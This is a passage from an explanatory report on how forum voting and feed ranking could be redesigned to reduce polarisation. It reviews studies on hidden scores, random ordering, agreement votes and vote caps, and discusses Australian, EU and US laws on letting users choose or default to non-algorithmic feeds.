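The feed that limited very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement-based one. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more. This suggests that calmer feeds don't have to make people's experience worse, and that the worse experiences in Stray and colleagues' study came from particular rankings. But Bluesky's users lean left, and these results are about what people saw and how they thought others felt, not whether they came to like their opponents more.

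Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or design such feeds. If enough readers adopt these feeds, authors will have a reason to write posts that rank well in them.

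## How could a forum's voting and sorting be redesigned?

A forum that ranks comments by votes can change what people read without a new recommender system. It can change who sees the scores, what a vote means, how much each vote counts and how the total affects the order. Bridging-based ranking would reduce the majority's advantage, but it needs enough votes from each side to work. The other options mostly address different problems, and few have been tested for their effect on people's opinions.

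| Fault | Possible change | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| People copy earlier votes | Hide scores for a time | Behaviour: how many replies people write, and how good they are |
| Early posts keep the top places | Show posts in random order | Opinions, in two short experiments |
| People upvote what they agree with | Add a separate vote for agreement | Vote totals only |
| A few members' votes count for much more | Cap or flatten vote weights | Nothing |
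| Everyone gets the majority's ranking | Count votes from people each reader trusts | What the feeds contain, not how readers respond |
| Votes reward popularity more than quality | Let software rank comments by their wording | Perceptions of the comments, and feelings about parties in one test on social media feeds |

### Hiding the score

If people upvote a comment partly because others have, a forum can hide the score while the first votes come in. Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 34 programming and data science communities that hid scores with 34 similar ones that showed them.

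| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per answered post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies, per answered post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code, per answered post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

A reply counted as poor if moderators had deleted it or its score was zero or less. Tausczik and Cupani argue that visible scores discourage some people from replying but reward those who make the effort to write code. They don't claim to have proved this, because moderators chose whether to hide scores. Before matching, the communities that hid scores also had about twice as many moderators, so stricter moderation may explain some of the extra deletions.

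The change was also weak. Half the communities hid scores for an hour or less, and readers could still sort comments by votes and so guess which ones were popular. The study found no significant difference in how often people used words of agreement or disagreement. It didn't measure opinions, and results from a forum about Python are weak evidence about how people would behave in a forum about abortion.

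An experiment on Reddit's r/popular feed suggests that position matters more than the visible score. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts and asked which ones they would like to read. Hiding the numbers of votes and comments did not significantly change their choices. The odds that people would choose a post were about 40 per cent lower when it was placed sixth to tenth than when it was first, although fewer than 5 per cent of participants said position had influenced them. All ten posts were already popular, so readers may have learned little from the numbers. Still, a forum that hides scores but keeps sorting by votes probably leaves the stronger influence, position, in place.

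Hiding votes may also throw away useful information. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared people who could see earlier votes on explanations with people who voted independently. In an art course, visible votes concentrated support on fewer explanations, and a computer science course showed a similar but less certain pattern. The researchers suggest that this herding helped groups find good explanations more efficiently. That helps when some answers are better than others, but the benefit is less clear when a group herds towards one side of a political dispute.

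### Shuffling the order

Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, according to *Consumers and Curators* (2017). Chan, Saha and colleagues suggest shuffling the top few posts so that votes depend less on position, but they haven't tested this.

In the earlier example of two posts and a 60/40 split of opinion, the minority's B post kept the top slot if it started there. If the forum showed the posts in random order to the first 100 readers, the A post would lead by 30 votes to 20. If the forum then ranked by votes, the A post would take the top slot and get 48 of the next 56 votes. A short period of shuffling therefore removes the advantage of being early, but makes the majority more certain to win.

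Permanent shuffling would avoid this, but readers would see the worst comments as often as the best. Tausczik and Cupani also cite theoretical work in which forums that rank strictly by rating attract better but fewer contributions than forums that divide attention in proportion to ratings.

A forum could instead keep its ranking and correct the votes for position. In the example, dividing each post's votes by the share of readers who saw it (80 or 20 per cent) turns 48 and 8 into 60 and 40, which matches the real split of opinion. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) proposes a more sophisticated method, which measures how people respond to position and to others' choices, then corrects for both. The majority's post would still rank first, but a good late post would have a better chance of catching up.

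Random selection is one of the few options that researchers have tested on opinions. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, three randomly chosen posts produced more consensus than either bridging or posts popular with the reader's own side. The other test, reported in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024), randomised whose opinions people read instead of the order of posts. Its 163 participants rated statements about spending money on climate change. After each rating, they read three other people's answers and could change their own. They then chose three people to follow in the next round.

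One group chose three people from a selection with similar views to their own and saw all three. The other chose three from a random selection but saw only one of them, plus two more people picked at random. Participants changed their ratings 22.9 per cent of the time in the first group and 27.4 per cent in the second. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

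People in the random group followed others whose ratings differed from their own by an average of 1.55 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.20 in the similar group. But they had a much wider range of people to choose from, and they still preferred those closest to their own view. The people they chose not to follow differed from them by 2.10 points. *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, the research group ROC-HCI's own summary, says that more randomness makes users "more open to differing views". The change in whom people followed supports this claim better than the evidence on whether they changed their minds.

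### Separating quality from agreement

An upvote can mean "I want to see more comments like this" or "I think this is right". If people use it for both, a careful argument for an unpopular view may score no better than a careless one. LessWrong therefore added a second vote to its comments to show how many people agree, and the EA Forum later did the same. This agreement vote is meant to have no effect on a comment's position or its author's karma, which the original vote still affects.

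If all 100 members of the 60/40 forum use the votes as intended, an A comment and a B comment of equal quality get the same karma and so rank equally. The A comment's agreement score is +20 and the B comment's is −20. Readers can still see which view the majority holds, but this no longer affects the ranking.

Members of both forums doubted that people would keep the two judgements apart, and some admitted that they couldn't themselves. An EA Forum post from the forum's first year with the second vote, *overall karma vs agreement karma*, found a strong relationship between the two scores. This may be because people overrate comments they agree with, as critics feared, but accurate comments may also be both more convincing and more useful.

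One commenter on the post suggested a more mundane explanation, the number of readers. A comment read by 1,000 people will usually collect more votes of both kinds than one read by 50, even if each reader judges quality and agreement separately. A better test would compare the percentage of upvotes with the percentage of agreement votes, or look at how individual members use the two buttons.

The second score may create problems. Another commenter noticed that the EA Forum comments with the highest agreement scores all defended something against criticism, mostly the movement's leaders or their decisions. Critics can see from such scores how outnumbered they are. One LessWrong member said that negative agreement scores made them want to stop commenting, while another liked the idea of high karma with low agreement, because it would mean they were adding an unusual perspective. Others worried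 that people would click "disagree" instead of replying. No published study appears to have tested whether the second vote keeps dissenters on a forum or changes what members believe.

### Limiting the strongest votes

Some forums weight votes by karma, a practice that led to a long argument about groupthink on the EA Forum. These forums could lower the maximum points per vote. In the earlier example, ten strong votes of 6 points each raised the A post to +70. With a maximum of 2 points, it would have reached +30.

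A commenter on *overall karma vs agreement karma* suggested a subtler limit, under which no more than half of a comment's upvotes could count as strong. Suppose a strong vote is worth 6 points and an ordinary one 2. Under the current rule, strong votes from five friends give a comment 30 points. Under the proposed rule, only two would count as strong, so the comment would get 18. A comment with two strong votes and nine ordinary ones would keep its 30 points because its support is broader.

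The same commenter suggested deducting one karma point from a member for each strong vote. Someone replied that this would hardly affect members with thousands of points but would deter newcomers, whose votes are already weaker.

Any cap also weakens the protection that unequal votes provide. Ten established members with 6-point votes can cancel the votes of 60 new accounts, but with 2-point votes they can cancel only 20. Nobody seems to have measured how often forums need this protection, or whether a cap would change what members post or think.

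### A separate score for each reader

A forum could let each reader decide whose votes deserve more weight. EigenKarma, a prototype built by volunteers, calculates a different score for every reader. If you upvote someone, the software counts that as a small sign of trust and extends some of the trust to the people they have upvoted. A post's score then depends on how much you trust those who voted for it. Fake accounts, however many there were, would have no effect on your ranking unless you or people you trust had upvoted them.

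As with other personalised rankings, people on each side may trust only each other and end up in a bubble. Newcomers may also struggle to be seen because nobody trusts them yet. The prototype also had a privacy problem, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted.

Changing whose votes count can greatly change what a forum shows its readers. *Cura* (2023) ranked the same Reddit posts using the votes of different groups of "curators". In a case study of r/politics, curators with different perspectives produced feeds with very different content. The results show that such a system can give readers what their chosen curators like, but they don't show whether those readers' opinions would move further apart.

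### Ranking comments by their wording

A forum could also use software to look for good comments directly. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, tested this on 460 American news readers. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, took comments from a New York Times opinion piece about politics and an article about restaurants. Each participant saw ten comments on each article, either the newest or those that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

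On the political article, readers found constructive and curious comments more informative, trustworthy and interesting than the newest ones. Their average rating for informativeness, for example, was about 2.7 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.1 for the newest comments. Readers also thought a new commenter would be less likely to get hostile replies, but the readers were no more likely to say they would return. Personal stories made no significant difference on the political article, but readers found that they made the restaurant comments more informative.

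Readers of the constructive comments also thought the commenters felt more warmly towards Republicans, but this wasn't a measure of the readers' own feelings. The study also didn't compare the new rankings with ranking by votes, so it can't show that software would choose better than readers do. Many participants disliked how long the constructive comments were. In Stray and colleagues' test of similar scores on social media feeds, promoting good posts alone didn't clearly reduce affective polarisation.

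*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) claims that ranking comments by a language model's quality ratings could raise the quality of the top comment in online mental health communities by up to 39 per cent. But the study used the same model's ratings both to rank the comments and to measure their quality, so an improvement was almost guaranteed.

### Sixty-six ways to sort the same comments

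*The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) compares 66 ways of ranking comments, using 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. The rankings combine eleven basic orders, including newest first, most upvotes and random, with two ways of treating comments chosen by editors and three ways of showing replies. The study measures how far each ranking favours comments that are positive, relevant to the article, varied in vocabulary or difficult to read.

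A ranking judged on relevance, for example, scores 1 on this scale if it puts the most relevant comments first as well as possible, 0 if it does only as well as a random order, and −1 if it does as badly as possible. Suppose the first ten comments would total 20 in relevance in a random order and 40 in the best order. A ranking whose first ten comments total 30 is halfway between the two, so it scores 0.5 for those ten. The full measure averages the scores for the first comment, the first two, and so on up to the first ten.

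Der Standard's default of showing the newest comments first favoured less relevant comments than random order did. Hiding replies raised the relevance score of the first ten comments by 0.18. Ranking comments by the upvotes a model predicted raised it by 0.30, but also favoured slightly more negative comments. Readers preferred shorter, simpler comments, while editors preferred longer, more complex ones.

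A default that sounds neutral can therefore change the tone and content of a discussion. But this was a calculation on old comments, and nobody read the reordered threads. The four measures also don't show which political views rose or fell.

### Why keep voting at all?

Voting is a cheap way to deal with spam and abuse because readers do it without pay. Tausczik and Cupani found more poor replies where communities hid scores, and they suggest that votes may be especially useful in large or controversial communities. Der Standard's articles attracted about 20,000 comments and more than 100,000 votes a day during the study. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each comment would need about 55 hours to read one day's comments.

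Der Standard manages without vote-based ranking as its default, but it has paid staff, volunteers and software to monitor comments. Many forums can't afford that, and some news sites have closed their comment sections instead.

A forum could use votes only to remove rubbish and show the remaining comments in random order. It might hide a comment only if it has a reasonable number of votes and at least 80 per cent of them are downvotes. In the 60/40 forum, an advertisement for fake watches would disappear, while a B comment that every A supporter downvoted would stay visible. The rule would not protect a minority of 15 per cent, because its comments could get 85 per cent downvotes and be hidden. Like most of these designs, it would need a trial on a real forum.

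## Should the law let users switch ranking off, or make that the default?

People who use Facebook or X have to accept the rankings the company offers, unless a law makes it offer others. Australia's Parliament passed such a law on 25 November 2026. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan behind the law as a switch to chronological defaults, but the plan in the official documents is less strict.

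### What Australia has passed

In September, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, and communications minister, Wells, announced a plan in *My feed, My Way* to require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows posts from the friends and creators the user follows. Albanese and Wells don't mention chronological order in the announcement. According to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*, the government avoided calling the plan "opt in" or "opt out" because a pop-up would offer both.

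The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published as a draft on the same day, leaves the details to the minister, who may require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools" that let people manage how a service's design features work for them. One such feature is a "recommender feature", which uses any information associated with a user's account to select material to display. Read literally, this definition covers a feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account. The minister's rules will therefore have to specify what opting out means.

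Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the tools stayed in the final version. But GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the vote only gave the minister the power to make the rules, and that the government was still consulting on them. The wider law takes effect after a 12-month transition.

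A company that breaches its duties under the law could be penalised up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Repeal may leave little time to see whether the feed choice works.

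The draft law requires a "safe online environment" and lists dangers such as child abuse, threats of violence and support for terrorism. Reducing polarisation isn't its main purpose. UTS (2026) analysed the draft and found little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to risks to democracy or elections.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to civic discourse and elections, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests.

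A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok responded to the rule in 2023 by offering Europeans a feed of videos that were popular where they lived and around the world. This stops the software from detecting that a particular viewer lingers on heated political arguments, but it still ranks videos by engagement. Some Australian campaigners wanted a similar rule that would make discovery feeds show what is broadly popular. Such a feed could bring back the majority amplification that occurs when a forum ranks posts the same way for everyone, and the most active users largely decide what everyone sees.

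The European law also doesn't make the alternative the default, and companies can make it inconvenient to use. In October 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and keep it. The apps had been returning people to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

In the United States, the main state laws on ranking protect minors. New York and California each passed a law in 2024 that restricts feeds based on information about users under 18 unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court declined to block California's rule on feeds in September 2025. For adults, the best-known federal proposal is the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in 2019, which would make large platforms offer a version that ranks posts using no data about the user except what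 they deliberately provided for that purpose. The Senate passed a version of the bill in July 2024 as part of a package on children's safety, but the House of Representatives never voted on it.

American laws of this kind also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected speech. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, as engagement-based feeds largely do.

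### What people would see instead

If Australia's rules don't cover the order of posts, a platform could remove recommended posts from strangers and still rank the rest by predicted engagement. Facebook's feed worked much like this in 2020, when it contained only posts from a user's friends, pages and groups. An Australian who opts out could therefore get a feed similar to the one critics were already complaining about in 2020.

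Even a properly chronological feed probably wouldn't change existing users' politics much in the short term. Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in attitudes when Facebook and Instagram users switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X. This may be partly because people keep following the accounts they found through ranking.

The choice might matter more to new users, who haven't yet followed accounts that the ranking suggested. In the X experiment, people's opinions shifted when they switched ranking on, although most of them had probably used the ranked feed before. But new users follow nobody, so a feed of followed accounts would be empty. Many will choose recommendations for that reason alone, so it would make sense to ask them again after a month.

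Chronological order also favours people who post often. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, 90 of which post once a day and 10 of which post 20 times a day. The ten busiest accounts supply 200 of the 290 daily posts in her feed, or 69 per cent. If the platform showed at most three posts a day from each account, their share would fall to 25 per cent. A law that required platforms to show every post, newest first, would rule out this cap. The problem is worse for politics, because the people who post most about it tend to have stronger views than everyone else.

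On Facebook in 2020, chronological order also reduced the share of uncivil posts but raised the shares of political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. A government that wants less hostility and less misinformation may therefore find that chronological feeds reduce hostility but increase misinformation.

Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them. He asks whether that would be so bad, since people might spend less time scrolling. They would then also see fewer hostile posts, unless they made up the time on another app. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, Instagram users who got a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

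### Why the default matters

Platforms can already satisfy some critics by adding a "Following" tab. GeekRadar explains that this isn't the same as a default, because a person can use the tab one evening and find recommendations on the opening screen the next morning. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* argues that a switch most people never find gives them no real control, and that the law should make the safer setting the default. It also warns that a platform can keep collecting data about people who have turned the recommended feed off.

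In a 2026 YouGov survey, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds, 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones and 28 per cent chose neither. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred algorithmic ones.

These figures show how much the default could matter. Suppose everyone who prefers the other feed changes the setting, and people who chose neither leave it alone. Then 46 per cent would have a chronological feed if ranking were the default, and 74 per cent if chronological order were. The gap grows if changing the setting is a nuisance:

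| How many people change the setting to get the feed they prefer | Chronological users if ranking is the default | Chronological users if chronological order is the default |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 46% | 74% |
| Half of them | 23% | 87% |
| A quarter of them | 12% | 94% |

In the bottom row, most people who would prefer the other feed stay on the default, whichever feed that is. This is the best argument for Australia's pop-up, which makes people choose, so the feed they get should depend more on their preferences and less on inertia. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would still have preferred algorithmic feeds not to be the default.

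Their preference makes sense if ranking does enough harm to justify overriding people's indifference, but the experiments don't show that it does. If the aim is to respect what people want, asking them is better than guessing. A pop-up can still be unfair if the company makes one button large and bright, describes the other feed as "limited", or asks again every week until people give in. Wells has said that platforms will have to respect people's choice, so the rules should set how soon a company may ask again.

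The heaviest users could weaken either approach. They see more posts than anyone else and, if they also write more, their habits affect other people's feeds. A law could move most Australians to a chronological feed while many of the most active writers kept the ranked one and continued to learn which posts it promotes. The poll doesn't show whether heavy users like ranking because it suits them or became heavy users because ranking kept them scrolling.

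The Rundown's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* concludes that nobody has yet shown feed choice to be an effective way to reduce harmful exposure, and that its strongest immediate justification is that it gives users more say. The same seems true for polarisation. People who want to see posts only from accounts they chose have a good claim to such a feed, even if it doesn't improve their opinion of the other party.

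### Data access and audits

Outsiders can't judge a ranking without examining it. After X published its code, researchers still couldn't tell why a particular person saw a particular post. Bagchi and colleagues needed a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect of Facebook's emergency changes. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended mandatory data access for independent researchers and audits by regulators, according to FST's *Joint committee stops short of recommending social media age ban*. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and requires those platforms to pay for annual independent audits.

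Australia's draft instead required companies to write a risk assessment at least once a year and give it to the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, within 30 days of a request. They would also have to assess any change to a service that could create new risks. For example, a company might have to assess a change that gave predicted replies more weight in its ranking if the change could spread threats. But an assessment written by the company is weaker evidence than a dataset that others can analyse.

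Audits wouldn't make anyone's feed less hostile by themselves. But unlike a feed switch, they could show which part of a ranking does damage, so that a company could fix it for everyone, including people who never change their settings. The risk is that a regulator with evidence that a ranking promotes hostile political posts may press the company to demote them, and someone would then have to decide which posts are hostile.

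That partly supports the complaint by the US ambassador to Australia, David Brat, that vague definitions of harm "will push platforms to censor lawful speech". The complaint applies much less to the feed choice, which removes no posts and leaves the decision to the reader. Piccardi and colleagues' reordering of hostile posts had the clearest effect on feelings towards the other party, but a government would have trouble requiring it without judging political speech. Bridging-based ranking avoids some of this difficulty because it relies on who approves of a post.

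Australia could also learn a lot from its own pop-up if platforms showed it to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else six months later. Researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime, and would soon see whether people's feeds became less hostile. Changes in how people feel about the other side would be harder to detect. If the pop-up moved an extra 30 per cent of users to a chronological feed, and each of them felt half a degree warmer towards the other side, the average would rise by only 0.15 of a degree. Even with 165,000 people surveyed in each group, the margin of error would be about that large.

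### Choosing someone else's ranking

A ranked feed and a chronological feed are two of many possibilities. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, suggests separating a social network from the system that ranks its posts. It argues that governments should encourage open alternatives and not treat chronological order as the final goal.

Bluesky already lets outside services choose posts and the order in which the app displays them. A university could offer a bridging-based feed, a newspaper could offer one with more news, and a reader who disliked both could switch to another feed without losing any friends or followers. If a law required Facebook or X to accept such feeds, researchers could test new rankings on phones as well as in desktop browsers, and no single company would decide how everyone's feed is ranked.

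Privacy is a serious problem, however. Many Facebook posts are visible only to friends, and an outside service can't rank them by content without reading them. The person who wrote a post may never have agreed to that, even if the reader has. A law could limit outside feeds to public posts, but this would leave out much of what people use Facebook for. Someone also has to pay for the computing, and a service funded by advertising would have the same reason to maximise engagement as the company it replaced.

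People might also choose feeds that separate them further. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger but also fewer tweets from political opponents. A party could offer its supporters a feed that showed only its own side, and some would use it. Others would never look for an alternative, just as many never open a "Following" tab. Listing a few outside feeds on Australia's pop-up would at least make them easy to find.
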